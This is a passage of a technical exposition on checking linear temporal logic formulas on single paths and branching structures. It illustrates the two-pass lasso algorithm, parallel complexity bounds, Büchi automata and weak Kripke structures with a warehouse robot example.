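If every position on the loop copies the value of the next position, then ψ holds nowhere on the loop, so φ U ψ is false everywhere on it. The algorithm computes this correctly because it starts from false and copies that value around the loop.

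Now suppose at least one position does not copy, and let d be the last one. The first pass gives d its correct value, because that value doesn't depend on what comes next. Each position from d back to ℓ either determines its own value or copies a correct one, so the value at ℓ is correct when the first pass ends. Only the positions after d can be wrong, since they copied the guess. The second pass starts with the correct value from ℓ, so it gives every position on the loop, and then every position on the stem, its correct value.

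The proof for φ R ψ is the same with true and false exchanged. A position copies the value at the next position if ψ holds and φ does not. If every position copies, ψ holds everywhere on the loop, so the formula is true, which matches the starting value.

In the F shelf table, d is position 4, so positions 5 and 6 copied the guess. For ¬empty U shelf, d is position 6, where the battery is empty and the robot is not at the shelf, so no position copies the guess and the first pass is already correct. Biere and colleagues also use the fact that one pass gives the correct value at the start of the loop. Their method has a constraint solver search for lassos of limited length that violate a requirement.

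A formula φ has at most |φ| subformulas, where |φ| is the number of labels and operators in it. For each subformula, the algorithm goes through the loop at most twice and the stem once, making at most 2n updates that each take constant time. The total running time is therefore proportional to |φ| × n, which is also the bound Goranko gives. Goranko defines "until" by looking ahead separately from every position, and points out that a naive program based on that definition would take time proportional to n² for each subformula.

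### Four requirements on the robot

The algorithm can now check four requirements on the robot's run. These are the final values, except in the row marked "first pass":

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | aisle | dock, low | dock | aisle | shelf | aisle, low | dock, low, empty |
| empty → dock | true | true | true | true | true | true | true |
| G (empty → dock) | true | true | true | true | true | true | true |
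| F shelf | true | true | true | true | true | true | true |
| G F shelf | true | true | true | true | true | true | true |
| low → F shelf | true | true | true | true | true | true | true |
| G (low → F shelf) | true | true | true | true | true | true | true |
| G dock, first pass | | | false | false | false | false | true |
| G dock | false | false | false | false | false | false | false |
| F G dock | false | false | false | false | false | false | false |

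The owner's requirement, G (empty → dock), holds, as the list of reachable states already showed. Since empty → dock is true at every position, each loop position copies the requirement's value from the next position, so the result is true only because the evaluation starts from true.

G F shelf also holds, because F shelf is true at every position. G (low → F shelf) means "whenever the battery is low, the robot still gets to a shelf later", and evaluating it correctly requires the second pass. The battery is low at positions 5 and 6, the same positions where the first pass left F shelf false. If the algorithm had stopped after the first pass, it would have rejected a requirement that the robot meets.

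F G dock means that the robot eventually stays at the dock for good, which does not happen in this run. This time the first pass wrongly makes G dock true at position 6, because the robot is at the dock there and the algorithm starts G from true. That one entry would have made F G dock true at every position.

On a lasso, G F p is true exactly when p holds somewhere on the loop, and F G p is true exactly when p holds everywhere on the loop. The stem doesn't affect either formula, but it can affect others. For example, the robot is at the dock with a charge of exactly 1 only at position 1, so F (dock ∧ low ∧ ¬empty) is true at positions 0 and 1 and false at every position on the loop.

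### Why LTL and CTL agree when nothing branches

Computation tree logic (CTL) is a temporal logic for branching structures. Each of its temporal operators comes with a quantifier, A for "on every path from here" or E for "on some path from here". AF shelf is true at a state if every path from it reaches the shelf, and EF shelf is true if at least one path does.

If every state has exactly one successor, only one path leaves each state, so A and E mean the same thing. Tauriainen and Heljanko prove in *Testing Spin's LTL Formula Conversion into Büchi Automata with Randomly Generated Input* that we can then turn any LTL formula into an equivalent CTL formula by putting A in front of each temporal operator. For example, G F shelf becomes AG AF shelf. The proof is by induction on the formula. If the translated versions of φ and ψ hold at the same states as the originals, then A(φ U ψ) and φ U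 ψ impose the same condition on the single path from each state.

This fails when the structure branches, as the example with the pallet shows. On every run, the robot either visits the shelf again and again or ends with an empty battery in the aisle, so the LTL formula G F shelf ∨ F G empty is true. The CTL formula AG AF shelf ∨ AF AG empty is false. Its left half fails because the robot gets stranded on some run, and its right half fails because the robot never gets stranded on the run where the way is always clear. The results differ because each run can satisfy either half of the LTL formula, while one half of the CTL formula has to hold for all runs.

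Because of this agreement, a program written for CTL can also check LTL formulas on a lasso. The standard CTL algorithm, which Goranko describes, also labels states with subformulas from the smallest up. Its running time is proportional to |φ| times the number of states and transitions. A lasso has as many transitions as states, so the running time is again proportional to |φ| × n. The algorithm also works on the robot's full graph of 30 joint states. Applying it once there shows that G (empty → dock) holds from exactly the 22 states that lead into the five-state loop.

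General LTL model checkers translate formulas into automata that read infinite traces, and this translation is easy to get wrong. Tauriainen and Heljanko used path checking to test the translators. They gave several translators the same random formulas and 100-state graphs and compared the results. When two results differed, the test program extracted a lasso that one automaton accepted and evaluated the formula on it directly, to see which translator was probably at fault. In one batch, the results from version 3.3.7 of the model checker Spin differed from a reference translator's in 907 of 7,788 comparisons. With version 3.3.10 they never differed, although that version sometimes failed to produce an automaton. Tauriainen and Heljanko also suggested that model checkers use the same simple algorithm to double-check their own counterexamples.

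Some temporal logics are no easier to check when nothing branches. The μ-calculus is a more expressive logic in which users can define new operators as the least or greatest solutions of equations and nest these definitions inside each other. "Until" and "release" are solutions of this kind to the two rules above. In *Mu-calculus path checking*, Markey and Schnoebelen (2006) proved that checking a μ-calculus formula on a deterministic structure is as hard as checking one on an arbitrary structure, because any instance of the general problem can be encoded as a deterministic one.

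## How hard is it to check a formula on a single path?

The table algorithm for a lasso takes time proportional to |φ| × n, so path checking is in P. The algorithm goes through the path one position at a time, because the value of an "until" formula can depend on its value at the next position. Theorists took seven years to determine whether many processors could share this work and finish much sooner.

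Stéphane Demri and Philippe Schnoebelen posed this question in 2002. Markey and Schnoebelen studied it a year later for LTL and several of its extensions, but the best bounds for LTL remained far apart, with an upper bound of P and a lower bound of NC¹. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input's size. The lower bound holds because a formula without temporal operators is an ordinary Boolean formula on a path with one position, and evaluating Boolean formulas is NC¹-complete.

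Bundala and Ouaknine (2014), in *On the Complexity of Temporal-Logic Path Checking*, report that researchers already suspected that the sequential algorithm was not the best possible. In 2009, Kuhtz and Finkbeiner proved them right by placing path checking in a class called AC¹(logDCFL). The name has two parts:

- AC¹ contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth can solve if each gate may have any number of inputs. Depth corresponds to parallel running time.
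- logDCFL contains the problems that a deterministic machine can solve in polynomial time with a stack and a logarithmic amount of other memory, which is enough for a fixed number of pointers into the input.

A circuit for AC¹(logDCFL) has logarithmic depth, but some of its gates each solve a logDCFL problem. Replacing each of those gates with a circuit of ordinary gates gives a total depth of at most about the square of the logarithm of the input size, so the class lies inside NC. For an input of size one million, the squared base-2 logarithm is about 400.

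### Long paths are easier than deep formulas

Suppose an algorithm already has the values of φ and ψ at every position of a finite path. At each position, the value of φ U ψ is then either determined by the values of φ and ψ there or the same as at the next position, as in the proof that two passes are enough.

If every position has its own processor, all the positions can be updated at once, in rounds. In each round, the processor for a position that is still copying checks the position it copies from. If that position has a value, the processor takes the value. Otherwise, it starts copying from wherever that position copies from. The distance it copies across doubles each round, from one step to two, four and eight. Twenty rounds are enough for a path of a million positions, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

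This method can evaluate an operator only after evaluating its subformulas, so a formula with 1,000 nested operators needs up to 1,000 × 20 rounds. The proof by Kuhtz and Finkbeiner removes the dependence on nesting depth.

### From a formula to a circuit

The proof is about finite paths, where the operators have slightly different meanings. F and U need a witness by the end of the path, while G and R concern only the positions that exist. X comes in two versions because the last position has no successor. At that position, "strong next" is false and "weak next" is true.

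The construction first pushes all negations down to the labels, using dualities such as the one between "until" and "release". This lengthens the formula by at most a constant factor. It then creates a small group of gates for each subformula at each position, following the rules that link one position to the next. For ¬empty U shelf on positions 0 to 6 of the robot's run, the circuit computes

u₀ = shelf₀ ∨ (¬empty₀ ∧ u₁), u₁ = shelf₁ ∨ (¬empty₁ ∧ u₂), …, u₆ = shelf₆.

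The result is a monotone circuit, which means that it contains only AND and OR gates. Its size is proportional to |φ| × n.

Evaluating an arbitrary Boolean circuit is P-complete, so translating the problem into a circuit does not by itself give an efficient parallel algorithm. Kuhtz (2010), in *Model Checking Finite Paths and Trees*, notes that evaluation stays P-complete for monotone circuits and for planar ones, which can be drawn without crossing wires. But efficient parallel algorithms exist for circuits that are both monotone and planar.

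Planarity alone doesn't help because three exclusive-or gates can replace a crossing. From a and b they compute a ⊕ b, then a ⊕ (a ⊕ b) = b on the left and (a ⊕ b) ⊕ b = a on the right, so the signals swap sides. AND and OR gates cannot do this. Suppose a planar monotone circuit swapped a = 1 and b = 0. Tracing the output 1 back through gates with value 1 would lead to a, and tracing the output 0 back through gates with value 0 would lead to b. These two routes would have to cross, so they would share a gate whose value is both 1 and 0, which is impossible.

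The circuit for a single operator is planar. In the example above, it looks like a ladder along the path. The circuit for a whole formula may not be planar. Kuhtz and Finkbeiner give the example ((a U b) U (c U d)) U e on a path of length 5. Its circuit contains five connected groups of gates with a wire between every two groups, so it can't be drawn on a flat sheet without wires crossing.

### Contracting the formula tree

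The algorithm therefore never evaluates the whole circuit at once. It works on the formula's tree, in which the leaves are labels and the inner nodes are operators, and attaches planar circuits to the tree's edges:

1. Take a leaf, the operator above it and the operator's other argument. The leaf's values are available at all n positions.
2. Insert these values into the operator's circuit. This leaves a planar circuit with n inputs, for the unknown values of the other argument, and n outputs, for the values of the operator.
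3. Remove the leaf and the operator from the tree. Put the new circuit on the edge above the other argument, join it to any circuits already there and simplify the result.
4. Repeat until one leaf is left. Feed its values through the remaining circuit and read off the value at position 0.

Suppose the formula contains φ U shelf, where φ is a large subformula that nobody has evaluated yet. The robot is at the shelf only at position 4. Inserting the values of "shelf" gives these results, where φᵢ stands for the unknown value of φ at position i:

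| Position | Value of φ U shelf |
|---|---|
| 0 | φ₀ ∧ φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ φ₃ |
| 1 | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ φ₃ |
| 2 | φ₂ ∧ φ₃ |
| 3 | φ₃ |
| 4 | true |
| 5 | false |
| 6 | false |

Three of the seven values are final before the algorithm has looked at φ. The other four need only a chain of AND gates.

The algorithm can contract a leaf before evaluating its sibling, so it can process many leaves in parallel. It numbers the leaves from left to right. In each round it contracts the odd-numbered ones, first the left children and then the right children, so that no two simultaneous steps interfere. Each round removes about half of the leaves, so a formula with 1,000 leaves needs 10 rounds, even if its tree is a single long chain.

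Each step of joining and simplifying the circuits is a logDCFL problem, because the circuits stay planar and all their open inputs lie on the outer edge. The procedure takes a logarithmic number of rounds of such steps, so checking the formula is in AC¹(logDCFL).

The difficulty of checking a path depends on the language used to write the property. Star-free regular expressions, which build patterns with union, concatenation and complement, can describe exactly the same properties of finite paths as LTL, but checking a path against one is P-complete. Kuhtz attributes the difference to the combination of concatenation and complement, since LTL has negation but no operator for joining two arbitrary patterns end to end.

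### From finite paths to lassos

A deterministic agent with finite memory produces a lasso, so applying the bound for finite paths takes one more step. An obvious idea is to replace the endless loop with a large but finite number of copies of it.

A 2005 theorem by Kučera and Strejček seems to support this. An LTL formula has the same value on two runs that differ only in how often a section repeats, once the number of repetitions in both exceeds a threshold set by the nesting of the formula's operators. For example, if the pallet strands the robot after some number of complete trips, a formula with at most ten nested temporal operators has the same value whether the robot completed ten trips or a thousand.

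*Path Checking for MTL and TPTL over Data Words* (Feng, Lohrey and Quaas, 2014) proves a version of this with a game between two players, Spoiler and Duplicator. Each round, Spoiler picks a later position in one of the two runs and Duplicator answers in the other. The number of rounds is the formula's nesting depth. If both runs begin with enough copies of the repeated section, Duplicator can always answer so that the remaining runs are identical or both still contain enough copies for the rounds left. Duplicator then wins, so every formula of that depth has the same truth value on both runs.

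These runs share the same infinite ending, however. Cutting a lasso off after some number of copies removes its ending, and this can change the verdict:

| Formula | Infinite run | Cut off at the dock | Cut off at the shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| G F shelf | true | false | true |
| G F dock | true | true | false |
| G F shelf ∧ G F dock | true | false | false |
| F G dock | false | true | false |

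For formulas without X, the ordinary finite-trace semantics gives the same result as repeating the last state forever, so G F p and F G p are both true exactly when p holds in that state. Adding more copies of the loop or cutting the trace at a different point does not help, because the agent is never at the shelf and the dock at once.

The published reduction in Kuhtz and Finkbeiner's *Weak Kripke Structures and LTL* has this flaw. According to their lemma, if some run of a structure whose loops never overlap, such as a lasso, satisfies φ, then so does a finite path that goes through each loop at most |φ| + 1 times. They add that for a lasso, a single check with |φ| + 1 copies of the loop is enough. Both claims rely on the ordinary finite-trace semantics. The robot's run is a counterexample to the lemma when φ is G F shelf ∧ G F dock. G F shelf alone is enough to contradict the claim about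 lassos, because complete copies of the robot's loop end at the dock. Kuhtz's thesis contains the same argument.

Feng and colleagues are more careful here. They limit the number of copies of every section that repeats finitely often, but keep the endless loop at the end. They then rely on a theorem in Markey and Schnoebelen's 2003 paper to get from this path to a finite one.

A correct reduction has to ensure that the cut cannot affect the value at position 0. This is possible with bounded operators, such as F₆ p ("p now or within the next six steps"), for which Kuhtz and Finkbeiner proved the same complexity bound. Let the lasso have n positions in its stem and loop together:

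1. Give every F, G, U and R the bound n − 1. This does not change any value on the infinite run. Within n − 1 steps, the run visits every position of the lasso that it can still reach, and the value of each subformula repeats with the loop. If "until" has a witness at all, it therefore has one within the bound, and the same holds for a violation of "release".
2. Find the largest number d of temporal operators nested inside each other. Each looks at most n steps ahead, so the value at position 0 depends only on positions 0 to d × n.
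3. Unroll the lasso to d × n + 1 positions and check the bounded formula on this finite path.

For the robot, n = 7, so G F shelf becomes G₆ F₆ shelf, which depends only on positions 0 to 12. The robot is at the shelf at positions 4 and 9, and every window of seven positions that starts between 0 and 6 includes at least one of these, so the bounded formula is true, as it should be. The unbounded formula is false on the same thirteen positions because the robot is at the dock at position 12.

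The unrolled path and the bounds grow only polynomially, so checking a lasso is in AC¹(logDCFL). The published theorem is therefore correct, although its proof needs this repair. A program that checks one lasso doesn't need to unroll it, because the two-pass algorithm handles the loop directly.

### Extensions that keep the bound and extensions that break it

Several additions to LTL make formulas much shorter without making finite paths harder to check in this sense. Other additions make checking a finite path P-complete, so an efficient parallel algorithm for it would give one for every problem in P.

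| Logic on finite paths | Example of what it adds or leaves out | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | | in AC¹(logDCFL) |
| LTL with past operators | "since", "yesterday" | in AC¹(logDCFL) |
| LTL with bounded operators | "within b steps" | in AC¹(logDCFL) |
| Metric temporal logic on timestamps | "between 1 and 5 seconds from now" | in AC¹(logDCFL) |
| Unary LTL | no "until" or "release" | in AC¹ |
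| LTL with exclusive-or | "exactly one of φ and ψ" | P-complete |
| LTL with chop | "the path splits into a φ-part and a ψ-part" | P-complete |
| Metric temporal logic on data words | "later, with a charge at least 3 higher" | P-complete |

The circuits for past operators are mirror images of those for future operators, so they are planar too. Past operators can also shorten a formula exponentially. As an example, Kuhtz and Finkbeiner cite the requirement that any later state agreeing with the initial state on p₁, …, pₙ also agrees with it on p₀. The formula for this requirement is short with past operators but exponentially long without them.

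Bounded operators are harder because even the circuit for φ U₃ ψ can be non-planar. Once the values of either φ or ψ are known, an equivalent planar circuit exists, so the algorithm builds the circuit only after evaluating one of the two arguments.

Bundala and Ouaknine extended the result to metric temporal logic (MTL), in which each position has a timestamp and each operator has a time interval. Suppose the robot has to reach the dock between 1 and 5 seconds from now. As "now" moves forward, both ends of this window move forward or stay put, so one window never lies strictly inside another. The wires for different positions can therefore run without crossing.

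They also found that formulas without "until" and "release" are easier to check. On a finite path, F p is always true up to and including the last position where p holds, and false after it. That leaves only n + 1 possible rows of values for F p, so an algorithm can tabulate the result of the rest of the formula for each one. The four requirements in the earlier table for the robot, from G (empty → dock) to F G dock, all belong to this fragment. Adding exclusive-or to the fragment doesn't change the bound.

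Checking a formula on a single path is P-complete if the formula can use exclusive-or along with "until" and "since". Bundala and Ouaknine show this using the problem of evaluating planar circuits with NOT gates, which is P-complete. They encode a layered planar circuit as a path and a formula, giving each gate a block of neighbouring positions that all hold the gate's output. A combination of "until" and "since" computes an OR gate by spreading the value "true" across the block, and "release" and its past counterpart compute an AND gate similarly. Exclusive-or with a label that is true only on that block computes a NOT gate by flipping the values there.

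Ordinary LTL can also express exclusive-or, as (φ ∧ ¬ψ) ∨ (¬φ ∧ ψ). But this form contains each argument twice, so a formula with many nested exclusive-ors grows exponentially when rewritten. An "if and only if" operator has the same effect, because φ ↔ ¬ψ means the same as φ ⊕ ψ.

The μ-calculus gains nothing from a single path, as Markey and Schnoebelen proved.

Data words, in which each position has labels and a natural number such as the robot's charge, cause a different difficulty. The intervals in MTL limit how much this number changes instead of how much time passes. Time only moves forward, but the charge falls and rises again, so the positions within a given range no longer form a window that slides along the path. Feng and colleagues proved that checking MTL on data words is P-complete. They also considered TPTL, a logic whose formulas can store a number in a register and compare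 later numbers with it. Checking TPTL is PSPACE-complete, even with only two registers.

Feng and colleagues' results cover some agents with unlimited memory, such as the robot that counts its shelf visits. They describe a run of such an agent by a stem, a loop and the amount added after each repetition of the loop. They show that checking a TPTL formula on such a run is PSPACE-complete.

### The remaining gap and long logs

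The exact complexity of path checking was still open in 2014. Bundala and Ouaknine reported no progress on the NC¹ lower bound in more than ten years, and Feng and colleagues also gave NC¹ as the best known lower bound. Improving the upper bound also looks difficult. The encoding of circuits still works without exclusive-or for layered planar circuits of AND and OR gates, so a faster path-checking algorithm would evaluate those circuits faster than any method known at the time. But the encoding uses past operators, and LTL with only future operators may be easier to check.

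For most logs, the sequential algorithm is already fast. Checking a formula with 20 labels and operators on a log of a million steps takes about 20 million updates, which an ordinary processor can do in a fraction of a second. If there are many separate logs, for instance from random simulations, each processor can also check a different one.

Kuhtz points out that an "efficiently parallel" algorithm may do polynomially more total work than the best sequential one. The bound therefore does not mean that a thousand processors make a check a thousand times faster. The result is more useful for hardware, where thousands of gates already work at once. Some tools already turn assertions in PSL, an industry standard that extends LTL, into monitoring circuits. Kuhtz and Finkbeiner suggest that such monitors could collect a block of steps and evaluate it in parallel.

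Typical requirements on agents don't need the planar circuits. Common patterns such as "respond" and "reach repeatedly" nest at most two temporal operators, so the method of doubling distances checks them in at most about 40 rounds on a log of a million steps. The method also works on a lasso. If a loop position is still copying after the distance has reached n, it takes the same starting value as in the two-pass algorithm.

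## How much harder does checking become when runs branch?

The two-pass algorithm works for a deterministic robot because there is only one run to check. If the environment can respond in more than one way, a requirement has to hold on every run, and there may be infinitely many.

### A robot that may have to wait

Suppose other vehicles sometimes block the robot's way while it is in the aisle. Unlike the pallet in the earlier example, they don't cost it any charge. The robot stays where it is and tries again at the next step. Each of the three reachable aisle states therefore gains an arrow back to itself. The states below have the numbers of the steps at which the original robot first reached them:

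| State | Joint state | Successors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (A, 2, back) | 0, 1 |
| 1 | (D, 1, back) | 2 |
| 2 | (D, 4, out) | 3 |
| 3 | (A, 3, out) | 3, 4 |
| 4 | (S, 2, out) | 5 |
| 5 | (A, 1, back) | 5, 6 |
| 6 | (D, 0, back) | 2 |

The graph still has only seven states, but on every trip the robot can wait any number of steps in state 3 and again in state 5. Most of the resulting runs are not lassos. For example, a robot that waits one step on its first trip, two on its second, three on its third and so on never starts to repeat itself. We could number all the lassos 1, 2, 3, …, because each has a finite description, but we can't number all the runs this way. Even if the robot waits at most once per trip, its runs correspond to the infinite sequences of zeros and ones, and Cantor's diagonal argument shows that there are too many of these to number.

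The battery requirement, G (empty → dock), is still easy to check. Waiting adds no new states, and the robot is at the dock in the only reachable state with an empty battery, so the requirement holds. But a list of reachable states isn't enough to check G F shelf, "the robot visits the shelf again and again", because that requirement depends on how the robot moves between states over an infinite run.

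### Büchi automata

The general method searches for a run that satisfies the negation of the requirement. It represents the negated formula by an automaton that reads a trace one position at a time. An ordinary finite automaton accepts a word if it ends in an accepting state, but an infinite trace has no end. A Büchi automaton has a different acceptance condition. It consists of:

- a finite set Q of states, some of which are initial;
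- a transition function δ, where δ(q, a) is the set of states that can follow q when the automaton reads the set of labels a;
- a set of accepting states, taken from Q.

The automaton accepts a trace if it can read the whole trace along some path that starts in an initial state and visits accepting states infinitely often. Other paths for the same trace may fail to do so.

The negation of G F shelf is F G ¬shelf, "from some point on, the robot is never at the shelf". Vardi, in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic*, gives a two-state automaton for formulas of this form:

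| State | Next state if the robot is not at the shelf | Next state if it is |
|---|---|---|
| q₀ (initial) | q₀ or q₁ | q₀ |
| q₁ (accepting) | q₁ | none |

The automaton can stay in q₀ as long as necessary, but it must eventually move to q₁ to accept. After that, a single shelf visit ends the path. The automaton therefore accepts exactly those traces in which the shelf visits eventually stop.

The choice in q₀ is essential, because no deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly these traces. Suppose one did. If we feed it steps without a shelf visit, it must eventually reach an accepting state. We then add one shelf visit, continue without shelf visits until it reaches an accepting state again, and keep repeating this. It has finitely many states, so it must be in the same accepting state at two of these moments. If we repeat the part of the trace between those two moments forever, we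 get a trace with infinitely many shelf visits, which the automaton would wrongly accept.

### From a formula to an automaton

*Complexity and Correctness of LTL Model Checking* (Katoen, 2007) describes a way to translate any LTL formula into an automaton. The method is closely related to the table for a lasso, where each column gives the truth values of all subformulas at one position. The automaton's states are the possible columns, and it can move from one column to another if the pair obeys the rules linking one position to the next. It starts in a column where the whole formula is true.

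There are three possible columns for F shelf, since F shelf cannot be false when the robot is at the shelf:

| Column | shelf | F shelf | Possible next columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | true | true | a, b, c |
| b | false | true | a, b |
| c | false | false | c |

These rules alone would let the automaton stay in column b forever, where F shelf is always marked true but the robot never reaches the shelf. Making a and c accepting, but not b, prevents this. The lasso algorithm avoids the same mistake by starting from false.

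Each "until" subformula φ U ψ has its own set of accepting columns, those where φ U ψ is false or ψ is true. An accepting run must visit every set infinitely often. A counter that tracks which set must be visited next turns this into an ordinary Büchi condition.

A formula with |φ| subformulas has at most 2^|φ| columns. Many requirements need far fewer states, but Katoen shows that exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable. His example is a formula that requires the labels at steps n to 2n − 1 to repeat those at steps 0 to n − 1. The formula's length grows only polynomially with n, but with a single label there are 2ⁿ possible first halves. The automaton must be in a different state after each one, or it would accept a trace whose second half repeats the wrong first half.

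### The product and the search

To check whether a structure K satisfies φ, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Form the negation ¬φ.
2. Translate ¬φ into a Büchi automaton.
3. Build the product, a graph whose nodes are pairs (s, q) of a state of K and a state of the automaton. Add an arrow from (s, q) to (s′, q′) if K can move from s to s′ and q′ is in δ(q, L(s)). The initial pairs consist of two initial states, and a pair is accepting if q is accepting.
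4. Search for an accepting pair that is reachable from an initial pair and lies on a cycle.
5. If there is none, K satisfies φ. Otherwise, take a path to such a pair, followed by the cycle repeated forever, and drop the automaton states. The result is a counterexample.

The algorithm negates the formula φ before translating it into an automaton. Vardi notes that translating φ first and then complementing the automaton in a straightforward way would cause a doubly exponential blow-up.

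For the waiting robot and G F shelf, the product has 7 × 2 = 14 pairs, all reachable. The pair (4, q₁) has no successor because the robot is at the shelf there. So no round trip forms a cycle among the pairs with q₁, and the only cycles among them are the waiting arrows at (0, q₁), (3, q₁) and (5, q₁). Each is accepting, so G F shelf fails.

The shortest counterexample moves from (0, q₀) to (0, q₁) and stays there. Without the automaton states, this is the run that repeats (A, 2, back) forever, in which the robot waits in the aisle on its way back to the dock. Every counterexample in the product ends with the robot waiting forever in one of the three aisle states. An owner who knows that the aisle always clears eventually can exclude these runs with a fairness assumption.

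If we remove the waiting arrows, the pairs with q₁ contain no cycle, so G F shelf holds. The lasso algorithm gave the same result for the original robot.

The search takes time proportional to the size of the product. It can use Tarjan's algorithm to divide the graph into strongly connected components, which are the largest sets of nodes that can all reach each other. An accepting pair lies on a cycle exactly when its component contains at least one arrow. Holzmann (1993) presented a simpler search that takes the same time, up to a constant factor, but needs less memory.

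The model checker Spin generates pairs only as the search reaches them, so it can find a counterexample without building the whole product. The robot's counterexample uses only 2 of the 14 pairs. *Verification and Attack Synthesis for Network Protocols* (2025) uses Spin to check LTL properties of finite Kripke structures.

### Why a violated formula always has a lasso as a counterexample

The algorithm finds a violation whenever one exists, even though it looks only for lassos and most of the robot's runs have a different shape. If some run violates φ, the automaton accepts its trace, so the product contains an infinite path that visits accepting pairs infinitely often. There are only finitely many pairs, so the path visits some accepting pair twice, at positions i and j with i < j. Following the path to position i and then repeating the part from i to j − 1 forever gives a lasso. This lasso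 also visits an accepting pair infinitely often, so its run violates φ too.

For example, the robot that waits one step longer on every trip violates F G ¬(aisle ∧ X aisle), which means "from some point on, the robot never spends two steps in a row in the aisle". So does a robot that waits exactly one step on every trip, and its run is a lasso.

The robot can take different transitions out of the same joint state on different visits, so the length of a counterexample lasso can exceed the number of joint states. The length of a shortest one is at most twice the number of pairs in the product.

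### What the check costs

The total running time is proportional to |K| × 2^O(|φ|), where |K| is the number of states and transitions in the structure and |φ| is the length of the formula. Lichtenstein and Pnueli analysed these two factors separately in 1985. Doubling the size of the structure doubles the time, but adding one operator to the formula can also double it. This exponential growth is usually acceptable because requirements tend to be short and structures large. A structure with a million states and an automaton with two states give at most two million pairs of states.

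Checking can take much less memory than storing the whole product. A nondeterministic algorithm can guess a path through the product one pair at a time, storing only the current pair, the next one and the accepting pair it must return to. Each pair takes a number of bits proportional to |φ| + log |K|. By Savitch's theorem, a deterministic algorithm can do the same with the square of that memory, although it may take much longer. LTL model checking is therefore in PSPACE, and Sistla and Clarke proved in 1985 that it is PSPACE-complete.

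If the formula is fixed and only the structure grows, model checking is complete for NL, the class of problems that a nondeterministic algorithm can solve with logarithmic memory. NL is contained in NC, so the work can be split efficiently across many processors even when runs branch.

### Where the hardness comes from

A branching structure can generate arbitrary sequences of choices, and an LTL formula can place complicated constraints on how these choices relate to each other. *The Complexity of Propositional Linear Temporal Logics in Simple Cases* (Demri and Schnoebelen, 2002) shows this with quantified Boolean formulas, such as "for every x there is a y such that x and y differ". Deciding whether quantified Boolean formulas are true is PSPACE-complete.

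They turn each quantified formula into a structure and an LTL formula. A run of the structure chooses a value for each variable in order and then passes through a checkpoint for each condition that the values must meet. After that, it returns to one of the variables and chooses again from there. The LTL formula has two parts:

- For each variable with "for every", the run tries both values before it goes back to an earlier variable.
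- At each checkpoint, the run passes through a state that represents a true part of the condition, given the current values.

In the example, a suitable run sets x to true and y to false, then x to false and y to true, and so on. Such a run exists exactly when the quantified formula is true. A model checker that could quickly decide whether all runs violate the LTL formula could therefore quickly decide every problem in PSPACE. Nesting just two temporal operators is enough for this construction.

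### The shape of the structure

Kuhtz and Finkbeiner asked which graphs make this kind of encoding possible. They call a Kripke structure weak if no strongly connected component contains two distinct cycles. Their main result is that model checking is in coNP for weak structures but PSPACE-complete for every graph that is not weak, if the labels can be chosen freely.

The waiting robot is not weak because states 2 to 6 form one component that contains both the round trip and the waiting arrows at states 3 and 5. The robot can return to state 3 by waiting or by making a round trip, so each return encodes one bit. A formula can distinguish the two cases because only the round trip passes the shelf.

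Kuhtz and Finkbeiner use such a pair of cycles to simulate any sequence of values for a single label p. They translate a formula about p into a formula about the two cycles. The new formula is true on some run exactly when the original is true on some trace. Demri and Schnoebelen had already proved that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a formula with one label is true on some trace. The graph stays the same throughout the proof and only the formula grows, so the result doesn't mean that a short requirement on the seven-state robot is hard to check.

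In a weak structure, a run that enters a component with a single cycle can only follow the cycle or leave for good. Every infinite run is therefore a lasso, which means it goes round some cycles a finite number of times and then repeats one cycle forever.

The number of repetitions can still be arbitrarily large, but a theorem of Kučera and Strejček shows that above a threshold, further repetitions don't change whether the formula holds. *Taming Past LTL and Flat Counter Systems*, by Demri, Dhar and Sangnier, extends this theorem to past operators and gives a threshold of 2d + 5 for formulas with at most d nested temporal operators. Every violated formula therefore has a counterexample of polynomial length, which the two-pass algorithm can check in polynomial time, so the problem is in coNP. The proof also avoids the flaw in Kuhtz and Finkbeiner's reduction to finite paths, because the final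 loop still repeats forever.

Suppose the original robot, which never waits, may break down at the dock with a full battery. If it does, it moves to a repair bay and stays there forever. This adds one state, with an arrow to it from (D, 4, out) and an arrow from it to itself. The round trip and the stay in the repair bay are cycles in different components, so the structure is weak. A formula with two nested temporal operators, such as G F shelf, has d = 2, so 2d + 5 = 9. Checking 11 lassos is then enough, ten where the robot breaks down after 0, 1, …, 9 trips and one where it never does.

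If the robot returns to work after its repair, the structure is no longer weak, because the repair and the round trip are now two cycles through the same dock state. The robot can combine these cycles in any order.

### When weak structures are hard or easy

Weak structures can still be hard to check. Kuhtz and Finkbeiner consider a chain of n states in which each state has an arrow to itself and one to the next state. A robot that goes through n phases in order, and may wait in each, behaves like this. If pᵢ labels phase i, then F (pᵢ ∧ X pᵢ) is true exactly when the robot waits in phase i. These formulas can replace the variables of any Boolean formula, and the robot's waits can represent any assignment of values to them. Finding a run that satisfies the resulting formula is therefore as hard as finding values that make a Boolean formula true, which is NP-complete. Checking that no such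 run exists is coNP-complete.

The problem is in NC if the graph of components has bounded depth, meaning that every run passes through at most a fixed number of them. Only polynomially many lassos are then relevant, and separate processors can check them in parallel. The robot with the repair bay is an example. The problem is also in NC for trees, because a finite tree has at most as many paths through it as leaves.

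Kuhtz and Finkbeiner also state a more general version without proof. It requires only that the number of routes through the components grows polynomially, where each loop counts as either skipped or taken. This count seems too coarse, because a formula's truth can also depend on how many times a run repeats a loop, up to about the length of the formula. A chain of log n loops has only n routes by this count, but the numbers of repetitions can encode about (log n)² Boolean variables. No known polynomial-time algorithm solves the resulting problems.

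The table shows how common features of agents affect the result. The last column gives the complexity when the formula is part of the input.

| Behaviour | Weak? | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed routine without choices | yes | in NC |
| One choice of shelf at the start, then a fixed routine | yes | in NC |
| A permanent breakdown | yes | in NC |
| Many one-way phases with possible waits | yes | coNP-complete |
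| A new choice of shelf on every trip | no | PSPACE-complete |
| Unlimited retries within a repeated task | no | PSPACE-complete |
| Up to three attempts on every trip | no | PSPACE-complete |
| Repairs followed by a return to work | no | PSPACE-complete |

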